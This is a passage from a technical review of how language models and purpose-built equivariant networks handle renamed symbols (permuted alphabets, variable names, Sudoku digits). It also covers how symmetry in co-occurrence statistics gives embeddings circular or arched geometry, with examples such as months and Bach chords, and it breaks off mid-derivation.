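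The argument also suggests why tying tokens to roles has a strong effect. If some tokens occur only as A and others only as B, swapping a token from one group with a token from the other produces a sequence that never appears in training. Only permutations within each group are still admissible, so the gradient can differ between the two groups. Musat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which pairs have a fixed order and the single matrix I splits into separate matrices for first members, second members and unrelated tokens. A head can then respond to a token's kind without comparing that token with others.

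## Renamed variables in large language models and symbol-equivariant architectures

Large language models learn from text in which most symbols have regular roles. For example, b follows a, and a variable called "total" usually holds a sum. When a tester renames such symbols, the model has to rely on the relations in the prompt instead of these regularities. If it fails, it may not have followed the relation, or it may have followed it but made an error because of something else in the new input, such as a longer number.

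### Analogies over a permuted alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did well on letter-string analogies, such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" The answer is i j k m, which replaces the last letter with its successor. Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) by putting a made-up alphabet before the problem. It begins x y l k w b f z t n j, so x y l k now becomes x y l w, and f z t n should become f z t j. They also tried steps of two letters, so that x l w f, for example, becomes x l w t.

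Relabeling the letters is valid here only because the prompt also relabels the alphabet. But the model's weights still encode the usual order, which competes with the order in the prompt, much as "Turing" competed with "Baker" in Musat and colleagues' setup.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell permuted up to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. The 136 human participants averaged 75.3 percent, compared with 48.8 for GPT-3, 35.0 for GPT-3.5 and 45.2 for GPT-4, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). These averages cover all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, so they don't isolate the effect of permutation. But the models did significantly worse on permuted alphabets, even when the change was small.

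Lewis and Mitchell also showed the models each fictional alphabet and one letter from it, then asked for the next letter. Accuracy was generally high, so the models could read the new alphabets.

Webb and colleagues answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the difficulty is counting. GPT-4 solved the permuted problems at roughly the human level when it could run code, and did much worse when it couldn't. A program can replace each letter with its position in the permuted alphabet, which makes that alphabet no harder than the usual one. GPT-4 still had to work out which relation the example demonstrated, so its success with code is good evidence that it could recognize the relation in a permuted alphabet.

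It is less clear that counting was the obstacle. Code also keeps the usual alphabet out of the calculation, and moving one letter along hardly requires counting. Repeated lookups may also contribute, since a model that finds the next letter 90 percent of the time gets three in a row right only 73 percent of the time. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones can number the alphabet as they reason, which would probably help with either difficulty.

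### Names and numbers in word problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark to test whether language models can still solve school mathematics problems when the names and numbers change. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection, into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning.

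Changing a name in a word problem, such as Mia to Omar, does not change the answer, so it tests invariance. Changing the numbers can require a different answer. If 3 boxes of 4 apples become 30 boxes of 47, the answer changes from 12 to 1,410. To change its output to match, the model must do a new calculation, which may be harder than the old one, and it can get this wrong even after setting up the problem correctly.

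Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical analysis that allows some problems to be harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only 8 models, even without correcting for testing 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so Długosz and colleagues included the sum of the base-10 logarithms of each problem's numbers in the analysis. This sum is 1.1 for the 3 boxes of 4 and 3.1 for the 30 boxes of 47. The drop was then no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models.

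The analysis could easily have missed a real drop of a few points in the other 12 models, because a model that gets 80 percent of the 100 original problems right has a standard error of 4 points on those problems alone. On the other hand, the agreement among the 25 models in the first study is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered versions of the same 100 problems. If the originals happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions.

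Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for causes. Gemma-2B, a small model, still did worse on the new versions when the examples were simply reworded, but not when they began by listing the given quantities. This suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what, the closest any of these cases comes to a lost relation. For Phi-2, the drop was no longer significant when the model answered with a Python program that did the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the original prompt format, and Długosz and colleagues suspect that these models were repeating patterns from training. These diagnoses are tentative because a drop can be significant with one prompt and not with another even if its size hardly differs. The models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

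### Renaming variables in code

Programs allow a cleaner test because renaming a local variable everywhere it occurs doesn't change what the program does. For example, "add one to x" and "add one to y" define the same function. Logicians call expressions that differ only in the names of their local variables *alpha-equivalent*.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested models on the same programs with the original names, with placeholders such as var0 and func0, and with misleading names from an unrelated program. The models judged whether a description fitted the code in one task, and chose between the correct description and the unrelated program's description in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

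| Task | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one description | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Judge one description | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Judge one description | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Choose between two | Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| Choose between two | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
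| Choose between two | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

With placeholders, the models rejected more of the correct descriptions, but they could still pick the correct one of two almost every time. So they could still tell what the code did, at least well enough to distinguish it from an unrelated program. This choice was fairly easy, since calls to outside libraries kept their names. With misleading names, the models chose the description of the wrong program in about a quarter of cases. Unfamiliar input can't explain this, because the misleading names were ordinary ones and the placeholders did little harm. Evidently, the models often followed the names when they conflicted with the structure of the code.

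Code completion gave similar results. Placeholders reduced the models' performance only a little, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly, but misleading names reduced the share of working programs by 17 to 34 percent. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites an earlier study of code search and clone detection in which misleading names also often hurt performance more than random ones. Shen and colleagues found that neither prompt instructions nor additional training removed the effect.

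They also ran a control in which the model had to identify the type of one variable, such as a list or a number, which it could work out from the surrounding operations. Renaming that variable changed accuracy by at most about 3 points in either direction, and none of the changes was significant. Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the model can find the answer without them. But the control changed only one name per program, while the other tasks changed many, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

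*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) gives some models a graph of the program's structure in addition to its text. Random names lowered the summary score of a text-only model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2 percent, but lowered the score of a model with the graph by 0.3 percent. The text contains the same structure, so the text-only model probably could have used it but failed to extract it.

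### Consistency in a newer model

Shen and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) includes a newer one, GPT-5.2, in tests on logic. In one task, the model has to find truth values that make a formula true. For "a or b", setting a to true is enough. If the tester renames a to c, the corresponding answer sets c to true.

To measure consistency, Işık and Li rename the variables of a formula in every possible way, undo the renaming in each answer and count the different answers that remain. If n versions of the formula produce u different answers, the *alpha-covariance* is

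1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)

It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. With six versions and two different answers, it is 0.8.

GPT-5.2 gave correct truth values for 99.7 percent of formulas, but its alpha-covariance was only 43 percent with three variables and 1 percent with five. Işık and Li switched off the model's reasoning for the alpha-covariance test, so the two results come from different settings. A formula can also have many correct answers, so a model may give a different one each time without making a mistake.

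Even so, 1 percent is implausibly low. Five variables allow 120 renamings and 243 sets of truth values, because each variable is true, false or left out. A program that picked a set at random for each renaming would produce about 95 different sets and score about 21 percent. The measure therefore almost certainly also counts the order in which the answer lists the variables. If so, a model that always lists all five alphabetically would score 0 even if its truth values never changed. The score is evidence that GPT-5.2's exact output depends on the names, but it provides little evidence about whether its logic does.

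### Early architectures with built-in symmetry

Other researchers have built networks that cannot depend on names, or depend on them less. In 2020, Gordon and colleagues built such a network for SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. In one SCAN test, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while other verbs appear in all combinations. Their network was equivariant to swapping the verbs, so what it learned about "walk twice" also applied to "jump twice". It solved this test but did not solve one with longer commands than those in training, because swapping words does not make a command longer.

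The *relational bottleneck* is a looser form of the idea. A network with this design passes on the results of comparing items but withholds the items themselves. One example is the Abstractor, which Altabaa and colleagues published in 2024. It computes the attention weights aᵢⱼ in the usual way but replaces the value vectors W_V xⱼ with learned vectors sⱼ that don't depend on the tokens:

ordinary attention: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

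Abstractor: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ

Suppose sⱼ depends only on the position j. In the sequence x y x, the third token matches the first and receives mainly s₁, whatever token x is. Li and Webb describe the symbol abstraction heads in language models as an instance of this design that emerges from training. The design doesn't guarantee equivariance, because the weights aᵢⱼ still come from the tokens' embeddings, and a poor embedding can distort the comparison.

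### One stream for each symbol

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer of Işık and Li does guarantee it. The designer first divides the vocabulary into tokens with fixed meanings, such as "and" or "not", and interchangeable ones, such as the variables of a formula. The model then makes one copy of the input, called a *stream*, for each interchangeable token. In its own stream, a token gets a learned vector that means "the symbol in focus", and all other interchangeable tokens share a second vector that means "some other symbol". The formula "a xor b" therefore becomes

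- stream a: focus xor other
- stream b: other xor focus

All streams pass through the same layers with the same weights. A single stream has limited information, because stream a would represent "b xor b" and "b xor c" identically. Each layer can therefore apply attention twice:

1. Every stream attends to itself. In stream b, the two formulas now look different, because "b xor b" has two symbols in focus and "b xor c" has only one.
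2. The model merges the streams by averaging them, except that each position with an interchangeable token keeps the vector from that token's own stream. Every stream then attends to this merged version, so stream a can use what stream b has computed.

The output score for a fixed token such as "and" is the average of its scores across all streams, while a variable's score comes from its own stream.

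To see why names can't matter, suppose that a renaming f swaps a and b. Stream a of the new formula is then identical to stream b of the old one, and vice versa. Since the streams share their weights, they compute the same vectors as before in a different order. The average doesn't depend on the order, and each variable's score moves with its stream, so the model M satisfies

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

Işık and Li call this property invariance, but this report calls it equivariance. Guan and Bradic assume a comparable symmetry for an infinitely wide model, whereas this property holds for a network of any size with any weights. A new variable only requires another stream, so the model can handle more variables than it had in training.

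### Is the standard architecture to blame?

Işık and Li compared this model with three others on propositional logic and on *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds "next" and "until" to describe how a system behaves over time. In LTL, the model has to write a sequence of states that satisfies the formula. They also made two harder versions of the training data, one with the variables renamed so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answer, and one with only a tenth of the data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the ordinary test set.

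| Model | Logic, fixed order | Logic, less data | LTL, fixed order | LTL, less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41.6 | 63.3 | 34.1 | 87.5 |
| Standard with renamed data | 93.9 | 57.5 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| Random embeddings | 93.3 | 55.2 | 95.9 | 87.3 |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.0 | 70.4 | 98.2 | 93.5 |

With the unmodified training data, the standard transformer scored 95.6 percent on propositional logic and 98.2 percent on LTL. Fixing the order of the names cut these scores by more than half, although the formulas were logically the same. The second model in the table uses the same kind of architecture but, judging by its name in the paper ("alpha-renaming"), renames the variables at random during training. This restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The standard transformer was therefore capable of the task and failed because its training data made names informative.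 This fits Li and Webb's finding that a role code doesn't require a particular architecture.

Işık and Li argue that only a change of architecture, not data augmentation, can remove a model's sensitivity to names. Their LTL results hardly support this, since the model trained on renamed data was only 0.3 points less accurate than theirs and had an alpha-covariance of about 99 percent. Augmentation still can't give an exact guarantee.

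The built-in symmetry has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. With a tenth of the data, the new model was the most accurate on both tasks, by 7 points on propositional logic and 4 on LTL. After training on propositional formulas with at most five variables, it solved 97.6 percent of a validation set with up to ten, compared with 87.9 percent for a standard transformer trained on formulas with up to ten. On LTL, all the methods generalised about equally well to larger formulas, which Işık and Li attribute to the difficulty of reasoning about time rather than about relations between variables.

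Removing parts of the model supports this explanation. Without any attention to merged streams, accuracy on larger formulas fell from 95.1 to 72.4 percent for propositional logic but only from 90.5 to 84.1 percent for LTL. Propositional formulas contain operators such as "exclusive or", which require the model to relate one variable to another.

Işık and Li also converted a standard transformer that had already learned the task. They used its embedding of one variable as the "focus" vector and its embedding of another as the "other" vector, kept the remaining weights and trained it further. After one pass through the LTL data, compared with about 50 in the original training, the converted model scored 85.9 percent on the larger formulas. The same design trained from scratch, without merged streams, scored 84.1 percent. Most of what the standard model had learned evidently didn't depend on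 which variable was which.

The main drawback is that computation grows with the number of streams. Ten variables are manageable, but Işık and Li expect programs with hundreds of local variables to require a prohibitive amount of computation.

### A symbol axis for puzzles

In Sudoku, swapping all the 1s and 4s in a puzzle should swap them in the solution. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, build this symmetry into small networks that solve puzzles by applying the same block of layers many times. Earlier networks of this kind, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), store one vector for each cell and have a separate embedding for each digit.

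The new model, SE-RRM, stores a vector for every combination of cell and digit. If a cell contains a 3, its vector for 3 is a learned vector d and its vectors for the other digits are zero. In a 4×4 puzzle, that cell is (0, 0, d, 0). Since d is the same for every digit, the model represents a 3 only by its place along this extra *symbol axis*. Each layer has three steps:

1. For each digit separately, the cells attend to one another. This can reveal, for example, that a row already contains a 3.
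2. Within each cell, the digits attend to one another. If all the other digits are impossible, this step can raise the score for 3.
3. A small network with the same weights everywhere processes each vector.

Finally, the model computes one score for each digit in each cell. Swapping two digits only swaps two slices of the symbol axis, and none of the steps depends on the order of the slices. The method is close to that of Işık and Li, except that it shares information between symbols through attention instead of an average.

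Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three networks on 1,000 puzzles of the usual 9×9 size, each in many augmented versions. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, without tools.

| Model | 9×9 solved | 4×4 solved | 16×16 cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 63.5% | 0% | cannot run |
| TRM | 71.9% | 0% | cannot run |
| SE-RRM | 93.7% | 95.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21.7% | 100% | no solutions |

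HRM and TRM can't run on 16×16 puzzles because they have no embeddings for the numbers above 9. SE-RRM can run on them. It solved none of them completely, but it filled in 52 percent of the empty cells correctly, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing.

The zero scores on 4×4 puzzles are harder to attribute to unfamiliar symbols, since HRM and TRM had learned the digits 1 to 4 in training. Their position encoding may be responsible. Both models number the cells in a single sequence, so the cell below a given cell is nine places later in a 9×9 puzzle but four places later in a 4×4 one. SE-RRM avoids this problem by encoding rows and columns separately. Testing TRM with the same two-dimensional encoding on 4×4 puzzles would show how much of the failure is due to position encoding.

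Exact symmetry accounts for about 4 of the 22 points by which SE-RRM leads TRM on 9×9 puzzles. When Freinschlag and colleagues let each digit have its own embedding but kept the symbol axis, the model still solved 89.7 percent. The training settings also matter. When both models used TRM's settings, with the same position encoding and the same rule for ending training on a puzzle, TRM solved 79.4 percent and SE-RRM 68.4. With SE-RRM's settings, TRM solved none. Each model does best with settings chosen for it, so neither comparison is neutral. Freinschlag and colleagues also mention that TRM's original paper reports 87.4 percent for a version that works only on grids of one size.

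On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, SE-RRM scored 45.3 percent and TRM scored 44.6 percent. The difference is no more than chance, but SE-RRM needed only 8 augmented versions of each puzzle instead of about 1,000, because it didn't have to learn from examples that colours are interchangeable.

### When names carry meaning

In a maze, the symbols for a wall and the starting point are not interchangeable. When Freinschlag and colleagues enforced symbol equivariance anyway, SE-RRM solved no mazes. With a separate embedding for each symbol, it solved 88.8 percent, compared with 85.3 percent for TRM.

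Exact equivariance also prevents a model from preferring one unused symbol to another. Suppose the input x contains neither u nor v, and let π swap them. Then πx = x, so

f(x) = f(πx) = πf(x)

and u and v must get the same score. This may explain the complete failure on mazes. The symbol that marks the path presumably appears only in the solution, so it would tie with any other symbol missing from the unsolved maze. The same tie arises when a program needs a new variable name. Any unused name will do, but an exactly equivariant model needs some additional rule to pick one. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer can't produce a new variable at all, because it creates streams only for variables in the input. Işık and Li suggest keeping some streams in reserve for this purpose.

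Even for local variables in code, whether renaming is admissible depends on the task. Renaming never changes what the program computes, but it can change the best description of the program. A function that multiplies a price by 0.2 could calculate a tax or a tip, and the variable names may be the only clue. A model that ignored the names would have to describe both functions the same way. Some of the loss that Shen and colleagues measured with placeholders may therefore be justified, but following a misleading name when the code contradicts it is an error.

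A model can also start out symmetric and learn exceptions. SE-RRM's version for ARC-AGI learns an additional vector for each colour in each type of puzzle. These vectors are identical at first, so all colours are interchangeable, but training can make the vectors differ for a puzzle in which one colour has a special role.

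## Symmetry in the training data and the geometry of embeddings

The Symbol-Invariant Transformer and SE-RRM treat symbols alike by design. A model with no built-in symmetry may still learn symmetries present in its training data. In one well-studied case, the vectors for January to December in several language models lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Moving every month forward by one corresponds to rotating the circle by 30 degrees, so the vectors are approximately equivariant to shifts of the calendar.

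Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months occur near each other, adjusted for how common each month is, depends mainly on the interval between them. For example, January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December.

### From word counts to vectors

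The theory concerns *word embedding models* such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector for each word. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often occur near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* measures the departure from this:

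Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts. It can't exceed 2.

Earlier work had shown that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding vectors whose dot products wᵢ · wⱼ match the entries Mᵢⱼ. The best solution comes from the *eigenvectors* of M, the vectors that M only stretches or shrinks, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. An eigenvector φ of length 1 with eigenvalue λ gives word i the coordinate √λ · φ(i). A model with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

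### Why a cycle gives a circle

Suppose Mᵢⱼ depends only on the number of steps between i and j around a cycle. Then each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Such a matrix is called *circulant*.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The row for spring is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), the row for summer is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2), and so on. The matrix has these eigenvectors:

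| Eigenvector | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the row for spring by the cosine gives 1 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.8, which is 0.8 times the cosine's entry for spring, as it should be for an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The constant eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, which disappears when researchers subtract the average vector, as they usually do before plotting. The next two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues. After scaling, they place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The last eigenvector moves the seasons alternately up and down by 0.22 in a third dimension, which bends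 the circle into a saddle. The months have the same saddle shape.

The argument works for any number n of evenly spaced words. Let C(a) be the entry for words a steps apart, and try a wave v with vⱼ = exp(iθj), where i is now the imaginary unit and θ is a whole multiple of 2π/n. Then

(Mv)ⱼ = Σₐ C(a) exp(iθ(j + a)) = [Σₐ C(a) exp(iθa)] vⱼ

The bracket doesn't depend on j, so v is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. Because C(a) = C(−a), the waves for θ and −θ have the same eigenvalue, and combining them gives a cosine and a sine.

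Symmetry alone doesn't determine which wave has the largest eigenvalue. If opposite seasons had the value 0.5 and neighbouring ones 0.2, the alternating eigenvector would have an eigenvalue of 1.1, and the two eigenvectors that form the circle would each have 0.5. The most prominent difference would then be between spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other. For the months, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue.

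The geometry also depends on the type of symmetry. If months were interchangeable, like the variables of a formula, every pair of different months would have the same entry in M. All the eigenvalues except the one for the constant eigenvector would then be equal, and the months would all be equally far from each other, in no order.

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that their shapes agreed closely. The predicted overall size was often wrong, because the simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues and the real matrix has many. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on 17 million words. Replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average over all pairs the same number of months apart preserved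 most of the variation (R² = 0.87). The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with the predicted 30 and 60 degrees.

"May" disrupts the circle of month vectors because the word is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they located the circle. Storan and colleagues instead kept only the occurrences of "May" next to a number or another month, about one in six, and the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual month vectors rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

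### Scales with open ends

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 aren't neighbours. If the co-occurrence of two years depends only on the distance between them, M is still constant along each diagonal, but it isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for entries that decay as exp(−distance/σ), with the years rescaled to run from x = −1 to x = 1. The eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, but conditions at the two ends of the range now determine their frequencies. For example, the frequency k of a sine sin(kx) must satisfy tan k = −σk.

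With σ = 1, the first coordinate is proportional to sin(2.03x), which rises over most of the range. The second is proportional to cos(3.29x) minus its average, which is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Plotted against each other, the two form an arch, and further waves add ripples to it.

On a circle, a shift is an exact rotation because the sine and cosine have the same frequency. Here the frequencies are 2.03 and 3.29, so no rotation of the plane moves every year forward by ten. The ends of the scale break the symmetry, much as the ends of the MIDI range do for transposition. The curves for real year embeddings also have kinks at the two world wars, which break the symmetry slightly. Karkada and colleagues attribute these kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars.

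A linear probe can nevertheless recover the date x from these waves, because a weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line. The possible error shrinks as the probe gets more waves. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this for the years 1900 to 2020. Statistics that depend only on distances can therefore produce vectors that reveal the absolute year.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

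So far the derivation has used only how often months occur with one another, but the circle can also appear without that information. Karkada and colleagues set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which turns all 144 of those entries of M into zeros. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, although deleting real sentences would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values that had been removed.

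The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". Suppose each word i has its own time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

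for some function K that depends on g. The symmetry now covers all seasonal words, and so does the yearly wave. With 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, M has a million entries, and removing the months' own entries changes 144 of them. The leading eigenvectors hardly move, and the months get their coordinates from those eigenvectors.

The circle remains only because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the model fits the broad pattern in M but not the gap. If there were a dimension for every word, the dot products could match every entry of M, including the artificial zeros, and the circle would disappear.

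In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the entries between months. The months came out in order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words for their association with particular months, so this test shows that a few words can carry information about the months' order. The test with the full vocabulary is better evidence that a model would find this information unaided.

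### Chords in Bach

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other groups of transformations. They assume that M has the same entry for the words x and y as for gx and gy, for every transformation g in the group, and that for any two words, exactly one g turns the first into the second. They prove that the embedding coordinates then come from the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest independent blocks of matrices that combine as the transformations do. For shifts around the calendar, these blocks are rotations of a plane by multiples of 30 degrees per month, which gives the sines and cosines again.

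Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. Transposition can turn C major into D major, and inversion, the reflection built into Music102, turns C major into F minor. For any two triads, exactly one of the 24 combinations of transposition and inversion turns the first into the second.

The data are 371 Bach chorales containing 24,374 chords, 78 percent of which are triads. Two chords count as occurring together if they are at most three places apart. To measure a symmetry, Storan and colleagues replace each set of entries of M that should be equal under it with the set's average, then calculate how much of the variance remains. The table gives the result for four candidate symmetries, along with the number of free values each leaves in M. Without any symmetry, M has 300 free values.

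| Assumed symmetry | Free values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Transposition, with each major chord equated with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |

Adding inversion removes seven free values and barely worsens the fit. The PLR group, another group from music theory, is built from moves such as C major to A minor. It leaves the same number of values free but fits far worse, so the number of values doesn't explain the good fit. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close to 0.822 either.

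This is a weaker symmetry than an equivariant next-chord predictor would need. M corrects for how common each chord is, so if Bach favours some keys, whole sequences would be asymmetric but R² need not fall. M also ignores the order of the chords. In the step from G major to C major, the root falls by a fifth. Inversion turns it into a step from B♭ minor to F minor, in which the root rises by a fifth. The co-occurrence counts treat G–C and C–G as the same pair, so they can't show whether Bach uses the two directions equally often, and next-chord predictions depend on how often he uses each.

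In the two leading dimensions, the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size. Both follow the *circle of fifths*, in which C is next to G and F. Each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees. That is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are 30 degrees apart on the circle. This plane should come first if chords a fifth apart occur together more often than chords a semitone apart. The symmetry is the same as for the months, with inversion added, but the co-occurrence counts produce a higher-frequency wave.

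The predicted and actual embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 when the chord labels are shuffled. In the next two planes, the similarity is 0.94 and 0.80. These figures are calculated after a *Procrustes alignment*, which finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one set of vectors onto another. Because the prediction also takes its free values from the same chorales, the 0.98 mostly measures how symmetric the counts are.

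In a more demanding test, Storan and colleagues fitted each version of M to some of the chorales and used it to predict embeddings made from others. The version with transposition and inversion reached a cosine of 0.892 when fitted to only 12 chorales, while the version without any symmetry needed about 50 to do as well. When fitted to half of the collection, the version without symmetry was slightly better.

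### From word embeddings to deep networks

The theorems apply to models that give each word one vector and fit co-occurrence counts. A transformer changes a word's vector according to its context, and there is no proof that its activations must have the same shape, so the evidence for transformers is empirical.

Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months and the arch of years in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. When the prompt was just the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, but after "The month of the year is" it moved towards its place on the circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes an ordered circle of months in a two-layer transformer that learned to list the words that had occurred so far in a passage of Wikipedia text.

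For chords, Storan and colleagues used ChordBERT, a transformer with 4.7 million parameters trained to fill in missing chords. They averaged its activations for each triad over all the chorales, and the circle of fifths appeared again in the third layer. The match with the prediction was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. They had picked this layer because it showed the pattern strongly, and they estimated the free values from the activations instead of from Bach's counts. The result shows that the average activations are nearly symmetric, but not that the co-occurrence counts caused this symmetry. A music transformer could also have such averages and still respond badly to a transposed melody.

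The link to the training text is also uncertain in their third example, the positions of 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere plus a definite series of finer waves. The activations followed this series in five of seven large language models, but hardly at all in GPT-OSS-120B. Storan and colleagues found a weaker version of the series in the word counts of four old astronomy books, but they had selected those books from 24 because their counts correlated with the true angles. They found no such correlation in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Nobody has measured whether co-occurrence in the large models' training text has this symmetry.

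### A circle is still an absolute code

A fixed interval is a fixed rotation on the circle of months, as it is in Moonbeam's pitch embedding. A model therefore needs only one matrix for "three months later" instead of twelve separate facts. The dot product of two months' vectors also depends only on how far apart the months are, as in rotary position encoding, though it doesn't show which comes first. But each month has its own vector, which identifies that month regardless of which other months the text mentions. The embedding is therefore an absolute code from which relations between months are easy to compute.

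The days of the week form a similar ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined it in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the vector for a day steadily around the ring in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. Stating a clock time moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Different contexts shifted all seven vectors together but didn't rotate the ring. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. This doesn't conflict with the theory, which predicts only where the seven words lie, not the curve that researchers draw between them.

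A model may also represent the months as a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the same Llama model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August by 180 degrees, which would give the same answer.

The evidence comes from patching. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Across such patches from months to addition, the model gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers with an extra hundred. The circle was present at the word "August" throughout the layers, but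 at the end of the prompt, where the model works out the answer, it appeared only several layers after the sum. For this task, the model treats August as the number 8, its absolute place in the year.

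## What a pass or a failure reveals about internal representations

Feucht and colleagues had to change Llama's activations to find out whether it rotated a circle or added numbers, because both methods give the same answers. Tests of invariance and equivariance that use only outputs can't distinguish such methods, even if a model passes on every possible input and for every admissible transformation.

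### What follows from a perfect pass

If f is invariant to shifts, adding the same number to every pitch doesn't change its value. That number can be −x₁, which moves the first note to zero:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(0, x₂ − x₁, …, xₙ − x₁)

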